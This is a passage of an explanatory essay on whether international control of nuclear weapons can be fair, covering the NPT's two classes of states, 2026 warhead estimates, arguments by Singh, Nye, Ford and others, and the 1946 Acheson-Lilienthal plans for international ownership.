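# Fairness in the international control of dangerous technologies, and why the atomic bomb spread

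## A weapon that some states have and others may not

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they had a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Almost every other state has promised, under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Five of the nine also belong to the treaty, which does not prohibit them from having nuclear weapons.

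The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best-known example of international control, which means any rules, or any institution above the single state, that limit who may make, hold or use a dangerous technology. The idea is older than the NPT. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) looked to the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons on governing such technologies. On their account, the people who first faced the problem wanted to prevent destructive use and an arms race while still sharing the benefits of atomic energy widely. These aims conflict, since sharing the benefits can also spread the means of making bombs. When governments write the rules, a few of them usually have the technology already and most do not. Whether common rules can be fair to those without it has been in dispute since the 1940s, and proposals to control the most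 capable AI models, which a few companies build, mostly in the United States and China, have renewed the dispute.

### The material and the plants that make it

A state that wants a bomb needs scientists, money, know-how and fissile material. The fissile material, highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, is generally the hardest to obtain. No type of nuclear explosive works without it, as Friederike Frieß and colleagues of the International Panel on Fissile Materials explain in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda. Secrecy about the science could never have been as effective a barrier. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a group of advisers to the US State Department, noted in 1946 that competent scientists throughout the world already knew the principal findings behind the bomb.

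Neither material comes ready from the ground. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which cannot keep a chain reaction going. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically alike, so a plant has to sort them by a very small difference in weight, nowadays mostly in gas centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and another plant must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Engineers call the sorting of uranium enrichment and the separation of plutonium reprocessing. Both take industrial facilities, which outsiders have some chance of finding and watching. (Some chance only: North Korea revealed its enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010, and Frieß and colleagues believe that it runs at least one more.)

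Because fissile material limits how many warheads a state can build, analysts can roughly estimate the size of arsenals that governments keep secret. Kristensen and Korda work partly from the amount of fissile material each state has probably produced. They think North Korea may have enough for at least 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60.

Fissile material is hard to control because the plants that produce it are dual-use, serving both civil and military purposes. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent. Most regulators treat anything above 20 per cent as directly usable in weapons, and centrifuges can enrich uranium to levels below or above that threshold. Power reactors also inevitably make plutonium as they run, which is usable in weapons once a plant has separated it. Frieß and colleagues conclude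 that every state with a civil nuclear industry has some capability to produce material for weapons.

The size of a country's nuclear industry is a poor guide to its weapons. The civil enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands has a capacity of 5.1 million separative work units a year (the industry's measure of enrichment effort). Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta has less than a hundredth of that capacity, between 30,000 and 45,000 units, yet Pakistan has about 170 warheads and the Netherlands has none of its own. Japan, which also has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of it is stored in France and Britain, but the 8.6 tonnes in Japan are roughly two hundred times North Korea's estimated stock of 40 kilograms.

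Unlike Pakistan and North Korea, the Netherlands and Japan decided not to build nuclear weapons and accepted arrangements that let others check. These arrangements, called safeguards, consist of accounting, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. All of Japan's plutonium is under safeguards or comparable monitoring.

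### Three forms of control

Governments have tried or proposed three ways to control such a technology, and they differ mainly in whom they bind.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapon for every party on the same terms. Its parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) carried a message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres urging all remaining countries to ratify the treaty. The nuclear powers have still not joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The governments at the conference agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off setting up an international trust fund.

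A ban that binds every state equally can also be limited to one region. In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026), Latin American and Caribbean states agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to prevent the testing, manufacture and acquisition of nuclear weapons in their territories. None of them had nuclear weapons to give up, which presumably made equal terms easier to accept.

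A ban for some forbids the weapon to most states but tolerates it in a few. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main example. The great practical advantage of such a ban is that states that already have the weapon can join without first disarming.

The remaining form is ownership by an international authority, and the case for it starts from dual use. A state that promises to run its plants only for electricity can change its mind later, and its rivals know this. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by the State Department's advisers, centres its argument on this problem. It describes peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so a ban alone would rely only on each nation's word.

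The advisers did not think adding inspectors would solve the problem either. They cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to guard against diversion at one nationally run enrichment plant of the gas-diffusion type then in use, and that these inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. Inspectors would struggle to recognise techniques they had never heard of. They would also have to question the host country's good faith every day. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to start a secret programme itself. The advisers concluded unanimously that a ban policed by inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

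They considered outlawing atomic energy altogether but rejected the idea. They thought that no number of inspectors could suppress the search for knowledge and that the benefits were too promising to give up. They expected large power stations within a few years, radioactive materials for research, and perhaps treatments for cancer.

The plans of 1946 would have taken dangerous nuclear activities out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority would own the plants and the material, and once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, stocks of fissile material or raw materials, or the facilities to produce them. The Authority would spread its plants and stocks among countries to keep a strategic balance. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, and the seizure would warn other countries in time to respond. Such an authority is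 supranational, meaning that it can decide, own or enforce without the consent of each state concerned. Governments never created the Authority.

No nuclear treaty has yet combined equal terms with wide membership. The states that have nuclear weapons have not joined the treaty that bans them for everyone. International ownership would eventually have put all states on the same footing, but the one state that had the bomb would have had to give up its monopoly, and every state would have had to give up national control over the dangerous parts of the industry. Only the treaty that bans the weapons for some states has brought in most of the world, including the five oldest nuclear powers. Under that treaty, national governments keep their plants and inspectors check on them, a method that the advisers of 1946 had judged hopeless on its own.

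### The two classes of the NPT

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty's text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides them into two legal classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. The non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or acquire such weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards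 on all their peaceful nuclear activities. All parties keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promise to help one another do so. They also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no date for disarmament.

The treaty classes states by whether they had tested a nuclear device before a cut-off date. China first tested one in 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. India tested in 1974, so it cannot join as a nuclear-weapon state, no matter how many warheads it builds or how carefully it guards them. It could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. Changing the date would require an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

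The legal term "nuclear-weapon state" is therefore narrower than the everyday term "nuclear-armed state", which means any state that has the weapons, whatever its standing under the treaty. There are nine nuclear-armed states, five of which are nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. The Nuclear Museum notes that South Sudan, which has no nuclear weapons, never joined either. North Korea belonged to the treaty, withdrew on 10 January 2003 and tested its first device three years later.

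### Nine arsenals

The warhead figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles, whether on missiles, at bases or in storage. The last column adds warheads that a state has retired but not yet dismantled.

| State | First test | Standing under the NPT | Usable warheads | All warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state | 3,700 | 5,042 |
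| Russia | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 | 620 |
| Israel | None confirmed; armed since about the late 1960s | Never joined | 90 | 90 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Withdrew in 2003 | 60 | 60 |
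| Total | | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Some of these numbers are much less certain than others. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but puts its stockpile at about 90, partly because of the number of aircraft and missiles that could carry them. Governments that used to publish figures are also stopping. Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer disclose the size of its operational stockpile, and France followed in early 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the two sides' declarations of data under it ended as well.

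Warheads are also distributed very unequally among the nine nuclear-armed states. Russia and the United States own about 86 per cent of them. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but even if it passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still be only about a quarter the size of either the Russian or the US usable stockpile.

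The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300, and Kristensen and colleagues place the vast majority of that fall in the 1990s. It still shrinks a little each year because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads that they retired earlier. But the estimated number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025. Russia accounts for 91 of these, largely because of a revised estimate of its shorter-range forces. The number is probably rising even so, because China, India and North Korea appear to have added warheads, Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 to 260, and President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, adds that for the first time since 1972 no agreement limits the size of the American and Russian arsenals.

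The NPT gives the five nuclear-weapon states, and everyone else, the restraint of its other parties, several of which, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, own enrichment plants. The five did not need the treaty to keep their own bombs. The other parties' restraint is unusually voluntary, because any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. When the parties failed in May 2026, for the third conference in a row, to agree on how the treaty was working, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear-weapon states not to take the others for granted. She told reporters that it was wrong to assume non-proliferation obligations would hold if the nuclear-weapon states did not carry out their own obligation to disarm. A regime of this kind most needs the consent of the states that must stay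 weaker under it. On what terms would a state that could build the weapon accept that position, and why would it go on accepting it?

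## The fairness objection and the replies to it

India could build the bomb and refused the treaty's terms. It exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Singh asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they make their five recognised owners safer, and why deterrence would fail in India if it works in the West. He wrote that India's security lay in either universal disarmament or equal security for all, and that India could hardly accept a regime that arbitrarily divided haves from have-nots.

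Singh was making the fairness objection, the claim that a control regime is unjust because it binds states without the technology while those that have it keep it. His title echoed Indian officials, who had called the non-proliferation regime a form of apartheid since the late 1960s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998). The comparison with South Africa's system of white rule is loose, because that system classed people by race without their consent, whereas the NPT includes China among its recognized nuclear-weapon states and binds only states that joined. The comparison fits better in that no other state can gain that status, and several of the states that have it used to rule many of the non-nuclear states.

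Singh also applied the phrase to protection by nuclear weapons, not just ownership of them. According to him, nuclear powers protected themselves and their allies from Vancouver to Vladivostok, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and left only Africa and southern Asia without that protection.

### The objection step by step

As a formal argument, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

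1. States are equals in law, and each has the same right to security.
2. A rule that restricts some equals and exempts others is unfair unless a good reason supports the difference.
3. The nuclear order denies most states a weapon that a few keep for their own security.
4. No good reason supports that difference.
5. The nuclear order is therefore unfair.

Premise 1 should be only that each state's security counts equally when governments decide which weapons to forbid. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2013) describes a broader principle of the state system, under which states have an equal right to security and self-defence, "including in the possession of weapons". Taken literally, that would count against any arms ban, even one that applied to every state. But the conventions against biological and chemical weapons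 forbid those weapons to everyone, and Singh did not think that they infringed India's rights. He pointed out with some pride that India was an original party to them.

Nearly everyone accepts premise 2, but they disagree about what counts as a good reason. Tannenwald allows unequal rules if there is a principled basis for the inequality. Gary Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, points out that decent societies routinely restrict dangerous things: only licensed doctors may prescribe morphine, and California regulates flamethrowers. These examples help the nuclear-weapon states less than they seem to, because anyone who qualifies can become a doctor and a reckless doctor can lose the licence, whereas under the NPT no other state can gain nuclear-weapon status and none can lose it through misconduct. The treaty is more like a flamethrower law that exempts people who already owned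 one when it passed. Legislators may need such an exemption to pass any law at all, but that justification weakens the longer the exemption lasts.

Premise 3 assumes that the weapon is worth having. Christopher Ford, a former US official for non-proliferation, challenges this assumption in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011). Many critics of the NPT say that nuclear weapons have no real use today and that their owners can safely give them up. Ford replies that if these critics are right, going without the weapons is not much of an injustice, and if they are wrong, the weapons may be hard to abolish for good reason. Bass gives a grimmer example: if the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in the Cuban missile crisis, no foreigner would have complained about not sharing their fate.

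The critics can answer Ford's dilemma by pointing out that a weapon that is very valuable to a state with unarmed neighbours can be worth little once nobody has it. Tannenwald quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, as saying that states with nuclear weapons were "buying insurance against attack". All nine nuclear-armed states act as though their arsenals have some value.

### Outcome, procedure and promise

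The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and people who assert it are often complaining about different things: the outcome, the procedure or a broken promise.

The complaint about outcome is that a few states keep a means of security that the rest are not allowed to have. Tannenwald distinguishes states with their own nuclear weapons, states protected by an ally's (such as NATO members), and the rest, which have to rely on norms, law and morality. Need does not explain which states are in which group. The German political scientist Harald Müller (2008), in *Zwischen Macht und Gerechtigkeit* ("Between Power and Justice"), remarks that Britain and France could name no concrete threat and instead cited the uncertainties of the future, which would equally entitle Tonga or Botswana to the bomb. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Britain and France can cite Russia as a threat,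 but so can Poland and Ukraine, which have no nuclear weapons.

Critics also object that the procedure is unfair, because strong states wrote the rules and now judge others by them. Müller holds that a regime's legitimacy depends on a fair share in its central decisions as well as in its benefits. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions. States that neglect their own duty to disarm therefore help decide whether to punish others for breaking the duty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Even France, which qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's cut-off date, complained that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries", in a note that Dombey quotes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Weaker states do have some influence because NPT conferences decide by consensus, which lets them block a final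 document but not change the treaty.

(The American lawyer Thomas Franck, who wrote on fairness in international law in the 1990s, drew a similar line. He asked of a rule both that states accept the process behind it as legitimate and that it distribute benefits and burdens justly.)

A narrower complaint is that the nuclear powers broke a promise. In Tannenwald's view, the inequality was justified in principle by a bargain in which most states would forgo the bomb and the five nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The NPT was meant to be a "transformation regime", a stage on the way to a disarmed world. She argues that non-nuclear-weapon states now see it as a way to manage the status quo in the nuclear powers' interests. Egypt's ambassador Hisham Badr said that Middle Eastern states had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

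A government cannot press all of these complaints equally well. One that objects only to the broken promise implies that the inequality would have been tolerable if the five nuclear-weapon states had kept their word. Egypt, which joined the treaty, can say that those states are in breach, but India never joined, so Singh's case relies on the complaints about outcome and procedure. The complaints also call for different remedies. Giving non-nuclear-weapon states a larger say in enforcement would answer the complaint about procedure but would not eliminate any warheads.

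Müller adds two sources of grievance that do not appear in the treaty's text. In practice, honest members have to accept ever more inspection and export rules, while the five nuclear-weapon states are treated very leniently over disarmament. The nuclear order also looks to much of the world like a continuation of Western (and to a lesser degree Russian) imperial rule, with the bomb as a symbol of that power.

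In *Reviving Nuclear Ethics* (2010), Thomas Doyle argues that the legitimacy of the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons depends on the norm of disarmament. States without the weapon can justifiably tolerate the double standard as long as the nuclear-weapon states are committed to eventual disarmament and keep deterrence stable in the meantime. Without that commitment, Doyle thinks, tolerating the double standard looks like complicity in subverting the treaty. Some defenders of deterrence agree that this tolerance should have a limit. Michael Quinlan, whom Müller calls the dean of Britain's nuclear strategists, wrote that it "cannot be right to acquiesce uncritically for the rest of human history" in such a system (quoted in Perkovich's *The Diminishing Utility and Justice of Nuclear Deterrence*, 2011).

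### From a grievance to a bomb

An unfair nuclear order would not by itself entitle the states it disadvantages to build a bomb, although governments often argue that it does. George Fernandes, India's defence minister in 1998, conceded that an atom bomb was morally unacceptable, but asked why five nations that had it should tell India what weapons to have. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey said much the same in 2019.

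Bass calls this the argument from consistency and gives five replies. First, if building the bomb is wrong, other people's wrongdoing does not make it right. Second, societies may restrict dangerous things. Third, one breach of a norm does not cancel the norm. Fourth, a country may be worse off with an arsenal, in which case equality in arsenals is not worth having. Fifth, Bass takes the complaint about a hypocritical and racist world order seriously, but thinks it calls for more just policies from powerful countries, since bombs lift nobody out of poverty. He also gives a case in which consistency was followed all the way, and it is hard to see where the spread would have stopped. Soon after its own first test, Mao's China proposed to help Indonesia get the bomb, and Indonesia's foreign minister wanted more African and Asian countries to have it.

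All five replies argue against the supposed licence to build nuclear weapons. They do little to defend existing arsenals, and Bass acknowledges that much of the case against new nuclear-armed states also implies that the old ones must move towards disarmament. Showing that a bomb programme is wrong also does not settle how far other states may go to stop it, which *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement* (Lee 1995) treats as a separate moral question.

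The Kenyan scholar Ali Mazrui wanted more states to have nuclear weapons as a means to abolishing them, a reason that Bass's replies mostly miss. *Ali Mazrui's nuclear pragmatism* explains his view that a modest spread of the bomb to states in the global South was necessary for universal disarmament. According to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, he expected the spread to create such a sense of imminent peril that opinion would shift towards getting rid of nuclear weapons everywhere, and he thought the racial prejudice of the nuclear club's white members might even help, since they would sooner disband the club than share it. He recognised the danger, and worried more about a few more bombs in the Middle East than about a slightly larger number in Africa or Latin America, because a Middle Eastern war was more likely to grow into a world war.

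Mazrui concluded that African states should leave the NPT and not pursue a nuclear-weapon-free zone, as The Conversation's *Lessons from two pan-African giants on how to achieve genuine nuclear disarmament* recounts. By contrast, Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, had campaigned for abolition by non-violent means and hosted an assembly in 1962 on a world without the bomb.

Mazrui's mechanism has been partly tried. Pakistan and North Korea, both poor and deeply distrusted in Washington, carried out nuclear tests, and none of the five recognized nuclear powers dismantled any weapons in response. A defender could say that two new arsenals, neither of them African, were too few to cause the necessary alarm. But then the mechanism could work only in a more dangerous world than the present one, and the theory offers no way to limit that danger.

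India's own bomb did less for equality than Singh's title suggests. Once India had tested, he wrote that "nuclear weapons state" was an objective reality and not a status for others to grant, and he offered restraint of the kind that existing owners profess: a moratorium on tests, agreements not to use the weapon first, talks on ending the production of fissile material. India had improved its own position, while Bangladesh and Nepal stayed where they were. A critic in Himal Southasian rejected the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid altogether and argued that the nuclear threat to India had been falling before the tests, thanks to better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. (Pakistan is missing from that list.)

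### Nye's conditions for unequal possession

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defence, agreed that unequal possession needs a moral justification and tried to supply one. In a 2005 article for the Taipei Times, he argued that countries that judged impartially and paid attention to consequences could accept the inequality under four conditions. The owners would have to keep nuclear weapons only for self-defence, take special steps to make their use less likely, use them to help preserve the independence of all states and not to build empires, and reduce their arsenals as political conditions permitted. He thought the NPT came close to reflecting these conditions.

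Nye asked what states would have agreed to before the bomb existed. In 1939 they might have said that all should get the bomb or none. Had they known that Hitler's Germany would get it, they might have approved Roosevelt's decision to build it first. Nye thought the world could not now return to having no bombs, because some states would cheat on a promise to disarm, and the successful cheaters would most likely be secretive authoritarian ones.

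This defence works only if the owners meet its conditions, and Müller's 2008 survey of their doctrines suggests that they did not. France had announced that its nuclear umbrella also covered its supply of strategic raw materials, and for American planners the only remaining barrier to nuclear use was whether it would be militarily useful. Bass noted in 2020 that Russia under Vladimir Putin was threatening to use its weapons. The condition about reducing arsenals, however, is hard to fail, because the owners themselves decide what political conditions permit. Joan Rohlfing (2023) of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called Nye's conditions for just deterrence laudable but not achievable. Nye himself still saw an unresolved difficulty in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), because a weapon deters only if there is some prospect of its use, but a weapon that is easy to use could have highly immoral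 consequences.

A harder problem is that good conduct does not distinguish the five from other states. In 1998 India promised to use its weapons only in self-defence and offered agreements on no first use. If behaviour justifies possession, a newcomer that behaves well has as good a claim as the five. Nye has to answer that every additional nuclear-armed state adds some chance of an accident, a mismanaged crisis or a theft by terrorists, and that the people of other countries, who bear part of that risk, may refuse it. This is a good argument against a tenth arsenal, but it counts equally against the existing nine unless removing them is more dangerous than leaving them. The defence therefore depends heavily on Nye's pessimism about cheating.

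### Ford's case for putting survival first

Ford thinks that looking for fair conditions is a mistake. The Byzantines kept the recipe for Greek fire secret, and Viking settlers in North America would not let the native people have iron swords. As far as he knows, the people who went without never called it unfair. He finds the moral complaint curiously modern. (It probably is, but people also came late to the view that conquest and slavery were wrong.)

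Ford's main argument is that if nuclear weapons can destroy humanity, it hardly matters whether their distribution is fair. No earlier weapon could do this, with the possible exception of some biological ones. Letting more countries have nuclear weapons would not solve the problem, and an unfair arrangement that prevents the catastrophe is "a perfectly good solution". Ford accepts that whether anyone should have these weapons is a real moral question, but he denies that it is a question about fairness. He points out that campaigners for disarmament rest their own case mainly on danger.

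This defence holds only if the unequal order reduces the risk of catastrophe more than any fairer order within reach, and if its unfairness does no serious damage to stability. Ford asserts the value of stability without making the first comparison, and he explicitly sets aside whether disarmament is feasible. Tannenwald disagrees with him on the second condition. She reports that non-nuclear-weapon states which support the NPT have resisted stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and multinational control of nuclear fuel because they see the new duties as unfair. Her evidence is largely what diplomats say, and a government that dislikes inspectors for commercial reasons would probably also appeal to fairness. She concedes that security and economic interests may play a part, and that the regime had lasted more than forty-five years despite the complaints.

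She argues more convincingly that the grievance is common among states that are not seeking the bomb, so it cannot simply be an excuse for seeking one. She attributes the excuse theory to some conservative critics and quotes Ford's phrase "a cynical rationalization", but Ford also allows for genuine resentment in the same sentence. She and Ford are closer than her quotation suggests. Both expect the complaint to affect diplomacy, though they disagree about whether it should.

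The Australian theorist Hedley Bull gives a reason to doubt that Ford can separate order from justice so cleanly. Bull defined international order as the pattern of relations that sustains basic coexistence among states. Its rules require states to limit violence, respect each other's jurisdiction, and honour their undertakings. Under these rules, a broken promise to disarm would damage order as well as justice. Bull was already writing in 1975 of growing scepticism about the NPT and the wider effort to control the spread of nuclear weapons, in an article that O'Neill and Schwartz (1987) reprinted as *Rethinking Non-Proliferation*.

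### Safer if the neighbours go without

Most states also have a selfish reason to accept the inequality, because a state without the bomb is safer if its neighbours lack it too. Nye's article in the Taipei Times gives this as the main reason states keep to the NPT, and adds that inspections ease their fear that neighbours are cheating. Müller criticises the five but agrees that the benefit is real. Further spread would intensify the rivalry in which each state arms because it fears the others, make accidental escalation more likely and put more material within reach of terrorists. On this view, a non-nuclear-weapon state makes its promise chiefly to other non-nuclear-weapon states. Nye writes in *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* (2025) that most states accept some inequality because "anarchic equality" is more dangerous.

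The argument fails if more bombs would make the world calmer. Nye called that idea the "porcupine theory", because no country would dare to attack a neighbour with quills. He replied that it assumes perfect rationality in a world where accidents happen. He is probably right, though there have been too few nuclear crises to measure the odds.

The argument also requires that a state's neighbours really be bound, and some states' neighbours are not. Egypt renounced nuclear weapons while neighbouring Israel had them and stayed outside the treaty. Singh called India, which lies between China and Pakistan, the only country sandwiched between two nuclear powers. Mongolia is too, but his point about Indian security stands. The restraint of distant countries is worth little to states in such places, and unless an ally protects them, they have the least reason to accept the terms.

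Even where the argument holds, it shows only that an unarmed state gains when other unarmed states also refrain from arming. It gives no reason why the five should keep their weapons, so it explains why a state joins without showing that the terms are fair.

### Why a state may accept unfair terms

An invented illustration, with numbers that measure nothing real and come from no source, makes the difference between acceptance and fairness easier to see. Let S be the security that a state gains from other states' restraint, B the benefits it receives for joining, and C the cost of complying. If it stays out and tries for the bomb, let p be its chance of success, V the worth of the weapon to it, and K the punishment it expects. It joins if

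S + B − C is at least pV − K.

The starting values are S = 4, B = 1, C = 2, p = 0.5, V = 14 and K = 3. The table shows what happens when one or two of them change.

| Case | Joining: S + B − C | Trying for the bomb: pV − K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Refuses |
| Heavier punishment, K = 5 | 3 | 7 − 5 = 2 | Joins |
| Larger benefits, B = 3 | 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 | 4 | Joins |
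| Suppliers withhold technology, p = 0.4 | 3 | 5.6 − 3 = 2.6 | Joins |
| Larger benefits but a neighbour arms, B = 3 and S = 1 | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | 4 | Refuses |

Heavier punishment and larger benefits both produce a signature, and a list of parties would look the same either way. But the state that joins under threat ends up with 3, when it could have had 4 before the threat. The state that joins for the benefits ends up with 5. Only the second change improves its terms. Wide membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is fair, and in the NPT's case it proves mainly that joining beat the alternatives. (Punishment is not unfair in itself, since even equal rules need some protection against cheats.)

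The condition also shows which states receive benefits. If a poor state has a 0.1 chance of success, with V still at 14 and K at 3, trying for the bomb is worth 1.4 − 3 = −1.6. Joining is worth −1 even with no benefits and a compliance cost of 5, so the state would join. A state with a real prospect of a bomb can demand more. Such bargaining rewards the capacity to make trouble, and a state that never posed a danger may get nothing for its restraint.

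A state's consent to a treaty means more when it can realistically refuse. Singh raised this objection to the 1996 treaty to ban nuclear tests, which cannot enter into force until India and 43 other named states have joined. He called this requirement, which was added late, coercive and said it broke the rule that a treaty cannot impose duties on a state outside it. The clause imposed no legal duty on India, but India could not stay out without holding up the treaty for everyone else.

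The objection and the replies to it suggest five tests for any regime that controls a dangerous technology:

- Do the same rules bind everyone? If not, does the reason for the difference still hold, and will the difference ever end?
- Do states without the technology have a voice in writing the rules, judging breaches and changing the terms?
- Does a state get compensation for what it gives up, even if it could never have threatened anyone?
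- Can the weaker states enforce the promises that the stronger ones made to them?
- Can a state refuse to join, or later leave, at a cost it can bear?

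## Who disarms first and who holds a veto: the plans of 1946

In 1946 the American and Soviet governments each proposed a world in which no country had atomic weapons, so either plan would have ended with the same rules for everyone. They could not agree on when the United States, the only country with the bomb, would give it up, what other countries would have to give up first, and who could block the punishment of a country that cheated.

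### Before there was a bomb to give up

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. In his memorandum of July 1944, as Zaidi and Dafoe summarize it, Bohr warned of an arms race and asked for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". The memorandum gave no details of stages, verification or what would happen to existing plants. Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea, and in September they agreed to keep the project secret and to make enquiries about Bohr.

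The great advantage of Bohr's timing was that no country had a bomb in the summer of 1944, so none would have had to disarm first. The two sides would still not have been equal, because the United States was far ahead. But telling Stalin about the project would have given away less than Churchill feared, because Soviet spies were already reporting on it. A year later the United States had used two bombs, and any plan for control needed a timetable for giving up the rest.

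Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, drew up a timetable for international control in November 1945. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspection while gradually exchanging information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In December the State Department loosened the sequence so that a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. This was an important change because, under a strict sequence, anyone with the power to declare a stage incomplete could hold up everything after it.

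### Plants spread among nations

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, distinguished dangerous atomic work from safe work. The Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on uranium and thorium mining, the plants that make fissile material, and research on explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including work with research reactors, radioactive materials for medicine and, in time, power stations running on fuel leased from the Authority.

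This spared inspectors from having to judge motives. If no country may lawfully mine uranium, any national uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The leased fuel was a weaker point. The advisers counted on "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this turned out not to be possible. (It partly works for uranium, which a cheat would have to enrich again, but not for plutonium.)

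The strategic balance of plants was meant to protect members if the scheme collapsed. The advisers did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country it stood in, and they expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. But if a country seized the plants on its territory, it would face others with similar plants on theirs. The advisers acknowledged that while all the plants stood in the United States, other nations could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

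A balance of plants protects the countries that get a plant. The advisers did not say how many plants there would be, and a small state without one would still have depended on the goodwill of its larger neighbours.

The transition was much less equal than the final state. The Authority's first job would be to survey and control the world's uranium and thorium. The American bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the laboratory at Los Alamos would follow on a timetable that the advisers left to negotiation. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, wrote in the covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, which he did not specify, but that the plan did not oblige it to stop when it proposed the plan or even when the Authority opened. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition,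 the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the advisers had not wanted to write the section on stages because they feared it would express distrust of other nations and make the plan look American. They gave in because Acheson's committee insisted and somebody else would otherwise have written it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show where Americans would stand if someone double-crossed them.

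Bush had a better argument for going slowly. The US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Bush thought that if the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would have the stronger military. So ending the American monopoly all at once would not have made the two countries equal.

### What Baruch changed

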